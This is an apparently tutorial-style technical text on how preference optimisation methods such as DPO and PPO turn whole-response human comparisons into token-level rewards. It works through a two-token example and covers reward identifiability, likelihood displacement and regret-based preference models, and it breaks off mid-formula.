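# Estimating sequence-level returns from token-level rewards in preference optimisation

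## Text generation as a series of choices, and how two responses are compared

Preference optimisation trains a language model from comparisons. A person, or a model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these pairs then raises the probability of the preferred responses relative to the rejected ones. Developers usually do this after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to predict one token at a time, whereas preference training tunes the response as a whole and also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

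A token is the unit of text that a language model generates at each step, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A response of a few paragraphs contains several hundred tokens, which the model chooses one at a time. A person comparing two responses gives a single verdict on all of those choices together. Much of the theory of preference optimisation concerns how to combine numbers on single tokens into one score for a response, and how to work back from a verdict on the response to the tokens responsible for it.

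### Generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions for the sake of later reward, has a ready-made vocabulary for this. Its basic object is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, fit text generation into it in nearly the same way. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt $x$ plus the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token, which the model draws from a fixed vocabulary. The transition appends that token to the prefix:

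$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \dots, y_t).$$

The episode ends when the model emits a special end-of-text token, or when it reaches a length limit.

The transition is deterministic. When a language model emits "the", the next state is always the old prefix plus "the", whereas a robot that turns its wheels may slip. All the randomness comes from the model's sampling, so anyone with the model can return to a prefix and complete it again. This is how rollouts (completions sampled from a given prefix to the end of the response) estimate the value of a partial response.

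The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives each possible action its probability in each state. Here the policy is the language model itself. Since it generates a response one token at a time, the probability of the response is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. Several results about token rewards rest on this line and little else.

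### Reward, return, value and advantage

A token reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is a number given to the token $a_t$ in the context of its prefix $s_t$. It depends on the prefix because the same word, such as "not", can be right in one sentence and wrong in another.

The return is the sum of the token rewards over the whole response:

$$G(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t).$$

In other areas of reinforcement learning, researchers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Work on language models commonly sets $\gamma = 1$. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early and influential application of human comparisons to text, used this value, and Chen and colleagues still do. A reward on the last token then counts in full toward the return from the first token.

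The value of a prefix is the return still to come, on average, if the policy $\pi$ completes it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T} r(s_k, a_k) \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big].$$

The action value, or $Q$, is the same average once somebody has fixed the next token as $a$ and left the rest to the policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = r(s, a) + V^{\pi}(s'), \qquad s' = s \text{ with } a \text{ appended}.$$

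(If $a$ ends the response, the second term is zero.) The advantage is the difference between the two, and it measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that prefix:

$$A^{\pi}(s, a) = Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

The advantage at any prefix averages to zero over the policy's own choices, so some tokens get a negative advantage even where every option is good. Replacing $\pi$ with the best possible policy gives the optimal advantage. Regret is the negative of the optimal advantage, and some models of human preference use it in place of reward.

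A token can have a reward of zero but a large advantage, because it makes a good ending more likely. This is usual in language-model training. When the only reward comes at the end, the undiscounted return from every position equals the final score $r(x, y)$ (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). The value of a prefix is then the average final score of the responses the policy would generate from it.

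### From comparisons to scores

People who judge responses usually compare or rank them rather than give token rewards or any other numbers. In the 2020 summarisation work, they compared pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Turning these choices into scores requires an assumption about how the choices depend on the scores.

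The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Put another way, the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds.

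The model's probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons alone cannot fix the zero point of the scale. The InstructGPT team set it by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The model also allows for disagreement, which is necessary because the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. But it treats all disagreement as a sign that two responses are close in quality. Two groups of labelers who want different things would produce the same near-even split, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases.

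A reward model is a neural network $r_\phi(x, y)$ that learns such scores from data. It takes a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$ and outputs one number. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$ over the comparisons, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the model.

### The reference policy and the KL penalty

A reward model only estimates human preferences, and a policy optimised heavily against it will exploit its errors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested this by training policies against one reward model with different amounts of optimisation, then asking people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high. For the most heavily optimised policies, the reward model's scores were negatively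 correlated with human preferences.

The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts (usually the output of supervised fine-tuning). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures the distance moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

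Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. A response that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference policy incurs a penalty of $\beta \ln 2$ and needs that much extra reward to offset it. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference policy. Values in practice can be small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 with its larger reward models. The penalty keeps the policy among responses similar to those in the reward model's training data, and it also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single answer.

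### One verdict, many tokens

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its classical form trains a reward model and then optimises the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is an algorithm that raises the probability of actions with positive estimated advantage, lowers the others, and limits how far each update can go. It expects a reward at every step, and the reward model supplies one number per response. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write out what open-source implementations do about this:

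$$r_{\text{PPO}}(s_t, y_t) = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} & t < T, \\[2ex] r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} & t = T. \end{cases}$$

Each token receives its own KL penalty, but only the last token receives the learned reward. A sentence near the start therefore gets a learned reward of zero whether it improves the answer or ruins it. To distinguish these cases, PPO trains a second network, the value model, which estimates the value of each incomplete response. If the estimate drops after a token, that token gets a negative advantage, even though its learned reward was zero.

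Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a successor to PPO widely used for reasoning tasks, has no value model. It samples several responses to one prompt, compares each response's reward with the group's rewards, and gives every token in a response the same resulting advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO keeps the KL penalty out of the reward and makes it a separate term of the objective.

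Zhong and colleagues suspect that PPO underperforms in open-source practice partly because the reward is for the whole response while the algorithm works on tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compares two descriptions of text generation. In the first, the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action. In the second, each prefix is a state and each token is an action. Without discounting, the two have the same objective. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so the KL divergence between whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each prefix, and the learned reward counts once either way. The best policy is therefore the same under both descriptions, but the mismatch makes it harder to learn, because one number has to inform several hundred updates. An algorithm that has no information about which tokens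 contributed to the reward must average over many responses to find out.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the first description at its word and treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy during training. Its loss is

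$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the reward model's loss with $r_\phi(x, y)$ replaced by $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability at the start of training. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and each pair contributes $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The loss falls as the preferred response's ratio increases relative to the dispreferred response's. It can fall even when both responses become less probable, as long as the dispreferred response's probability drops by a larger factor.

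DPO still changes the model through its token probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that, within one pair, DPO gives every token of the preferred response the same upward weight and every token of the dispreferred response the same downward weight, regardless of what each token contributed. Yet the score inside the loss is a sum over tokens, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derive the same loss from summed token rewards.

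### The two-token example

A small example lets us check these quantities by hand. The vocabulary has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and every response is exactly two tokens long, so there are four possible responses and the length limit ends the episode. The uniform reference policy picks each token with probability 1/2 at each step, so each response has probability 1/4. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1. Before any KL penalty, the reward is zero for the first token and the terminal reward below for the second.

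| Response | Reward on first token | Reward on second token | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | ln 4 |
| *ab* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *ba* | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | ln 2 |
| *bb* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logarithms are there for convenience, since the Bradley–Terry formula exponentiates the scores and turns them into 4, 1, 2 and 1. The probability that a person prefers *aa* to *ba* is

$$p(aa \succ ba) = \frac{e^{\ln 4}}{e^{\ln 4} + e^{\ln 2}} = \frac{4}{4 + 2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

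These two responses end in the same token and differ only in the first, where neither of them earns any reward.

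## The return as a sum of token rewards

A person comparing *aa* with *ba* in the two-token example prefers *aa* two-thirds of the time, because its return is higher by ln 2. This calculation assumes that people judge a response by the sum of its token rewards. Researchers made the same assumption in work on robots and video games before anyone applied it to language models, and the token-level account of DPO depends on it.

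### The sum assumption and its premises

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons. Contractors watched two video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. From several hundred to several thousand such comparisons per task, the team fitted a network $\hat r(o, a)$ that gives a reward to every observation $o$ and action $a$. A choice between clips gives no direct information about single steps, so the team needed a rule connecting the two. They assumed that the rewards of the steps add up:

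$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the summed reward as the score. The team noted that summing without a discount assumes the person is indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and they thought a discount would also have been reasonable. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however much two clips differ in summed reward. The DPO loss has no term for random answers.

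In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula for text, with tokens in place of the robot's actions and complete responses in place of clips:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{N} r(s_t^w, a_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{M} r(s_t^l, a_t^l)\Big),$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the lengths of the two responses. The formula has four premises: quality is additive, both responses start from the same prompt, both run to a terminal end, and nobody discounts later tokens.

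Additivity places no restriction on the scores of complete responses, although it sounds like the most doubtful of these premises. A token reward depends on the whole prefix, so the last token's reward can reflect everything before it, including good sentences that contradict each other. Any score for a complete response can therefore be written as a sum of token rewards, if necessary by putting the full score on the last token and zeros elsewhere, as in the two-token example. The premise was more restrictive in the Atari experiments, where the reward depended only on the preceding four observations. For text, it matters when someone interprets the individual token rewards or scores part of a response.

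A common starting point is easier to arrange for text than it was for robots, because two responses can share a prompt. Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could reset the system to an arbitrary state, so their clips generally began from different states, and a person might prefer a clip merely because the agent started from a better position. It also matters that a response is complete, because the sum leaves out any reward that would have come later. A clip stops while the robot is still running, and a response that hits a length limit halfway through an argument has the same problem if people judge it by where the argument was going.

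The two clips in a pair had the same length, so adding a constant to every step's reward changed no comparison, and the team normalised the rewards to a mean of zero. Two responses can differ in length, so the same change can affect which has the higher return. If every token's reward rises by 0.1, a response that is 50 tokens longer gains 5 points more than its rival gains, which is one way that length bias arises.

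### Deriving DPO from token rewards

The original DPO derivation treats the whole response as one action. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the comparison, and Rafailov and colleagues could train the policy in 2023 without ever computing it.

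This shortcut does not work with token rewards. The probability that the best policy gives to a token depends on both the token's own reward and the rewards that may follow, so the token's reward cannot be recovered from that probability alone. The 2024 derivation avoids this problem by working backwards from the end of the response.

Start with one choice at one prefix $s$, and suppose that the soft values $V^*$ of all longer prefixes are already known. (The soft value is the best achievable expected future return after subtracting the KL penalty.) Choosing token $a$ is then worth

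$$Q^*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V^*(s'),$$

with $V^*(s') = 0$ if $a$ ends the response. The policy has to choose next-token probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\Big].$$

The solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

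We can verify this by substituting $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$ into the quantity being maximised. This gives $V^*(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, where it equals $V^*(s)$. The formula for $V^*$ is a softened maximum. It tends to the value of the best token as $\beta$ approaches zero, and to the average value of tokens drawn from the reference policy as $\beta$ grows.

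Together these relations form the soft Bellman equation, which links the soft value of each prefix to the soft values of the prefixes one token longer. (Rafailov and colleagues put the term $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside $Q^*$. Keeping it outside changes neither the policy nor $V^*$.)

Now take the logarithm of the optimal policy and write out $Q^*$:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

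The left side is the implied token reward. The right side is $Q^* - V^*$, the optimal advantage in its KL-penalised form. So the implied token reward is the token's own reward plus the change in soft value that the token brings about. Rearranged, the equation gives the original reward:

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

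Add this up over the response. The soft value of every intermediate prefix appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and vanishes. The soft value at the end is zero. Only the prompt's soft value survives:

$$G(y) = V^*(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The return is the prompt's soft value plus the summed implied token rewards. Two responses to the same prompt share $V^*(x)$, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula. Putting the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ then gives the DPO loss exactly, because the token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response. The term that cancels is also the same as before, since $V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$. (The 2024 paper has $-Z(x)$ in this place, which seems to be a slip and does no harm to the loss.)

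The derivation also works in reverse. If the token rewards are those implied by a language model itself, relative to any reference policy that gives every token some probability, then every soft value is zero and the model is already optimal. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always optimal for some token reward. This holds even for a model that writes nonsense, so the connection to what people want has to come from the preference data.

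### The derivation on the two-token example

The exponentiated returns of *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* are 4, 1, 2 and 1. With the uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, working backwards gives the soft values

$$V^*(a) = \ln \frac{4 + 1}{2} = \ln 2.5, \qquad V^*(b) = \ln \frac{2 + 1}{2} = \ln 1.5, \qquad V^*(x) = \ln \frac{2.5 + 1.5}{2} = \ln 2.$$

The optimal policy picks *a* first with probability $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2.5}{2} = 0.625$. After *a* it picks *a* again with probability $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{4}{2.5} = 0.8$, and after *b* it picks *a* with probability $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{1.5} \approx 0.667$. The four responses *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* therefore have probabilities 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125.

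The implied token rewards for *aa* are $\ln(0.625/0.5) \approx 0.223$ and $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.470$, which sum to ln 2. For *ba* they are −0.288 and 0.288, which sum to zero. Adding the prompt's soft value to each sum gives the returns, ln 4 and ln 2. The preference probability is $\sigma(\ln 2 - 0) = 2/3$, as before.

The first token had no reward of its own, but its implied reward is now 0.223 in *aa* and −0.288 in *ba*. These numbers are changes in soft value, which rises from ln 2 to ln 2.5 after *a* and falls from ln 2 to ln 1.5 after *b*. Of the total difference of 0.693 between the two responses, 0.511 now comes from the first token and 0.182 from the second.

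The derivation is also useful for generating text, because a partial sum of implied rewards contains the soft value of what comes next. The most probable partial response under the optimal policy is the one with the highest total of rewards so far, scaled reference log-probability and soft value of the remainder, so searching for probable text is the same as searching with a value function. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of one. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the preferred ones on 256 held-out prompts. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over one beam. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the team took as a sign of over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter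 model trained with PPO got worse beyond two beams. These results agree with the derivation but are weak evidence for it, since beam search was already a common way to improve the output of models not trained on preference pairs.

### Why whole-response pairs cannot reveal the token rewards

The example now has two sets of token rewards that explain the same preferences. There are infinitely many more. Take any function $\Phi$ of the prefix and add its change to each token reward:

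$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The function $\Phi$ is called a potential function, and adding its differences to the rewards is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, introduced this as a way to give a learning agent extra rewards, for example for getting closer to a goal, and proved that it never changes which policy is optimal. They also found that no other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, has this guarantee unless one assumes more about the decision process.

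The added terms telescope to $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(x)$ when summed over a response. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every response, the returns of all responses to the prompt shift by the same amount, $-\Phi(x)$, so the preference probabilities don't change.

The end condition is essential because, without it, all token rewards would count as equivalent. In text, each prefix has exactly one history, so any change to the token rewards is a change in potential, with $\Phi$ as the running total of the changes. The definition of equivalent rewards in the 2024 DPO derivation omits the end condition, although the theorem built on that definition does set terminal soft values to zero.

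The converse also follows from the running total. If two sets of token rewards give the same preference probabilities for every pair of responses to a prompt, their returns can differ only by a constant. The running total of the differences between their token rewards therefore equals that constant at the end of every response. Subtracting the constant from the running total at every position gives a potential function that is zero at the end of every response. Comparisons of complete responses thus determine the token rewards only up to potential shaping.

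Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a more general version for decision processes with a discount factor below 1 and possibly random transitions. Even infinitely many noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward only up to potential shaping, and they don't constrain it at all on transitions the agent can never reach. The potential must have the same value at every starting state, because the comparisons can be between trajectories that start in different states. Preference pairs for language models share a prompt, so the potential's starting value can differ between prompts.

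Here are three sets of token rewards from the same class for the two-token example. The front-loaded set uses a potential of ln 4 after *a* and zero everywhere else.

| Response | Original rewards | Implied rewards | Front-loaded rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0, 1.386 | 0.223, 0.470 | 1.386, 0 |
| *ab* | 0, 0 | 0.223, −0.916 | 1.386, −1.386 |
| *ba* | 0, 0.693 | −0.288, 0.288 | 0, 0.693 |
| *bb* | 0, 0 | −0.288, −0.405 | 0, 0 |

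All three columns give the same probability for every pair of complete responses. In the original rewards, the whole advantage of *aa* over *ba* comes from the second token. In the front-loaded rewards, *aa* gains 1.386 on the first token and loses 0.693 on the second. A developer could not determine which column is right from any number of complete pairs.

Comparisons of fragments could distinguish between these token rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, because they include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment. If people compared the first token *a* with the first token *b* and judged only those tokens, they would prefer *a* 50% of the time under the original rewards, 62.5% under the implied rewards and 80% under the front-loaded ones. But people shown half an answer may well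 judge how they expect it to continue. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories for this reason, although they make credit assignment harder. It cites earlier work in which regret predicted people's choices between segments better than summed reward did.

The theorems also require the noise in people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Under that formula, a choice probability of 2/3 means that the returns differ by ln 2. A person who always picked the higher return would provide less information about the reward, because their choices would show only the order of the returns. For example, changing the return of *aa* to 100 would not change any of that person's choices.

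DPO nevertheless arrives at one particular member of the class, because next-token probabilities must sum to one. If $\rho(s,a)$ is the implied token reward, this requirement reads

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\rho(s,a)/\beta} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 1$$

at every prefix. In the example, the first-token rewards exponentiate to 1.25 and 0.75, which average to 1. The front-loaded rewards exponentiate to 4 and 1, which do not, so no policy has them as its log-ratios. The requirement makes the soft value of every prefix zero, and each class contains exactly one set of token rewards with that property. Rafailov and colleagues prove the part that matters in practice: any token reward that fits the preference model has an equivalent that is the log-ratio of some policy. DPO therefore loses no generality by training a policy directly.

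The ambiguity matters to a developer who wants to know which words people liked, but not to one who only wants the policy, because every column of the table leads to the same optimal policy under the same KL penalty. The requirement that probabilities sum to one is a property of language models and provides no information about the people who compared the responses. An implied reward of 0.223 on the first token means that *a* improved the prospects under the optimal policy, but nobody may have cared about that token for its own sake.

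### Missing prefixes and random transitions

The uniqueness argument assumes that the data determine the relative score of every response to a prompt. Real datasets usually contain only a few of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. If the only comparison in the example is *aa* against *ba*, with its 2/3 preference, every policy that makes *aa* twice as probable as *ba* has the same, minimal DPO loss. One such policy keeps the first choice at 50–50, then picks *a* with probability 0.8 after *a* and 0.4 after *b*, which puts the entire difference on the second token. Another picks *a* first with probability 2/3 and leaves every second choice at 50–50, which puts the entire difference on the first token.

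The choice between them depends on how the network generalises from other prompts and on the details of its training. This may well work, since a model that has seen thousands of false statements in rejected responses could learn to lower the probability of false statements in general, and the implied rewards would then be lower on the false words. But the derivation doesn't guarantee it, and *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the tokens with the largest implied rewards change considerably during training. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same identity between implied reward and advantage but adds outside information, multiplying each sentence's implied rewards by a quality score from GPT-4.

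Random transitions cause a different kind of failure, which more data would not repair. In a conversation the user replies between the model's turns, and a model that uses tools receives search results or error messages that it did not choose. The value of a token is then its reward plus the *expected* soft value of the next prefix. Repeating the sum gives

$$G = V^*(x) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big]\Big).$$

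Each new term is the value of the next prefix minus its expected value before the transition. These terms are all zero when transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, they differ between the two responses and do not cancel.

The DPO formula fails if the example is changed so that the model chooses only the first token and a tool supplies the second by a coin flip. People still prefer *aa* to *ab* with probability 4/5. The model chose the same first token in both cases, so the log-ratios of its own tokens are identical, and the formula predicts 1/2 whatever the policy is. Including the tool's tokens in the sum, as if the model had written them, would let the loss fit the data, but only by training the model to overestimate how often the tool returns the preferred token.

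Rafailov and colleagues suggest extending DPO to conversations over several turns and to agents that browse the web. Their proof does not cover these cases, because it requires deterministic transitions and text that never returns to an earlier prefix. A deterministic calculator meets these conditions, since its output is a fixed extension of the prefix, but a live user can reply to the same prefix in different ways. How much the luck terms matter in practice depends on how widely outcomes vary for the same model behaviour. Skalse and colleagues also show that random transitions make the reward more ambiguous when it can depend on the next state. Even knowing the exact action value $Q$ of every action would reveal only each action's average reward over the possible next states.

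### Why preferred responses can become less probable

During DPO training, preferred responses often become less probable even as the loss falls and the gap between preferred and rejected responses widens. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

Part of the explanation follows from the definition of the implied token reward. Average it over the reference policy's choices at a prefix:

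$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. So the mean implied token reward under the reference policy starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as training changes the policy at that prefix. (The divergence in the training objective runs in the opposite direction, averaging over the trained policy's choices.) At the prompt of the two-token example, the implied rewards 0.223 and −0.288 average to −0.032. The average is negative because probabilities have a fixed total and the logarithm falls more for a loss in probability than it rises for an equal gain. For example, moving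 from 50–50 to 80–20 adds 0.470 to one log-probability and subtracts 0.916 from the other.

The same identity holds for whole responses, so text sampled from the reference policy must lose log-probability on average. The preferred responses are only part of that text, presumably the better part, so they might not lose log-probability themselves. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but note that developers often fine-tune the model on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference policy. If the reference policy has learned to produce text distributed like the preferred responses, then the average in the identity is an average over preferred responses, and their log-probability must fall on average.

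Their Reddit summarisation runs fit this account. With fine-tuning before DPO, the implied rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average implied reward showed little trend, and that of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. However, the argument applies to averages and assumes a reference policy that matches the preferred responses well, which brief fine-tuning on one response per prompt achieves only roughly. *Unintentional Unalignment* found displacement even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The identity is consistent with that result but does not explain why the preferred token loses probability.

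The loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable. With $\beta = 1$, if the preferred response's probability halves and the rejected response's falls by a factor of ten, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.182. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss is lowest when the rejected response's probability is close to zero, regardless of the preferred response's probability. If each pair has a single fixed label, no finite margin minimises the loss, so training can keep widening the margin for as long as it runs.

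That explains why the probabilities of both responses can fall, and similarity between responses may explain why they actually do. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested single DPO updates on 64 prompts. As people expect of DPO, one gradient step on an isolated pair made the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and barely changed the probability of unrelated text. But it also made responses similar in meaning to the preferred one more probable. In a large dataset this spillover would work in both directions, so a preferred response that resembles many rejected ones would become less probable along with them. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes the fall to similarity between the two responses in a pair, and finds that the average log-probability of both falls on test data as well as in training.

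Once a preferred response starts losing probability under DPO, it seems to keep losing it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) followed individual preferred responses through four passes over the data. Of those that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% with a modified loss that strengthens the penalty when a preferred response is losing probability. Random fluctuation is unlikely to produce such a steady decline, and the much lower figure under the modified loss suggests that the DPO objective is largely the cause.

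The lost probability goes to other responses, and whether the displacement does harm depends on which ones. In the two-token example, *ab* and *bb* have equal returns, so each has an even chance of being preferred when the two are compared. The optimal policy lowers the probability of both from 0.25 to 0.125 because *aa* is better than either, so the displacement is harmless in this case. *Unintentional Unalignment* describes displacement as not necessarily problematic, though catastrophic in some of its experiments. *Rethinking DPO* reports a shift towards responses that are unlike those in the training data and whose scores no comparison has constrained. The training loss is the same whether those responses are better or worse than the preferred ones, so a developer has to sample from the model to find out.

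## Whether a preference measures reward or regret

Comparing partial responses could answer questions about token rewards that comparing complete responses cannot, but only if we know what people judge when they read a partial response. They might add up the good and bad things in it so far, or they might judge whether the writer has made sensible choices, which depends on how the response is likely to continue. The two accounts make the same predictions for complete responses to the same prompt, but different predictions for most other comparisons.

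### The two preference models

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define both accounts for segments, which are stretches of behaviour that can begin and end anywhere. Write $\tau$ for a segment that starts at $s_1$, makes $k$ choices and stops at $s_{k+1}$. Its partial return is the sum of the rewards collected within it, $R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} r(s_t, a_t)$. The partial return model puts this sum into the Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues did for their robots:

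$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big).$$

It ignores everything before the segment starts and after it stops.

The regret model scores a segment by how far its choices fall short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} A^*(s_t, a_t),$$

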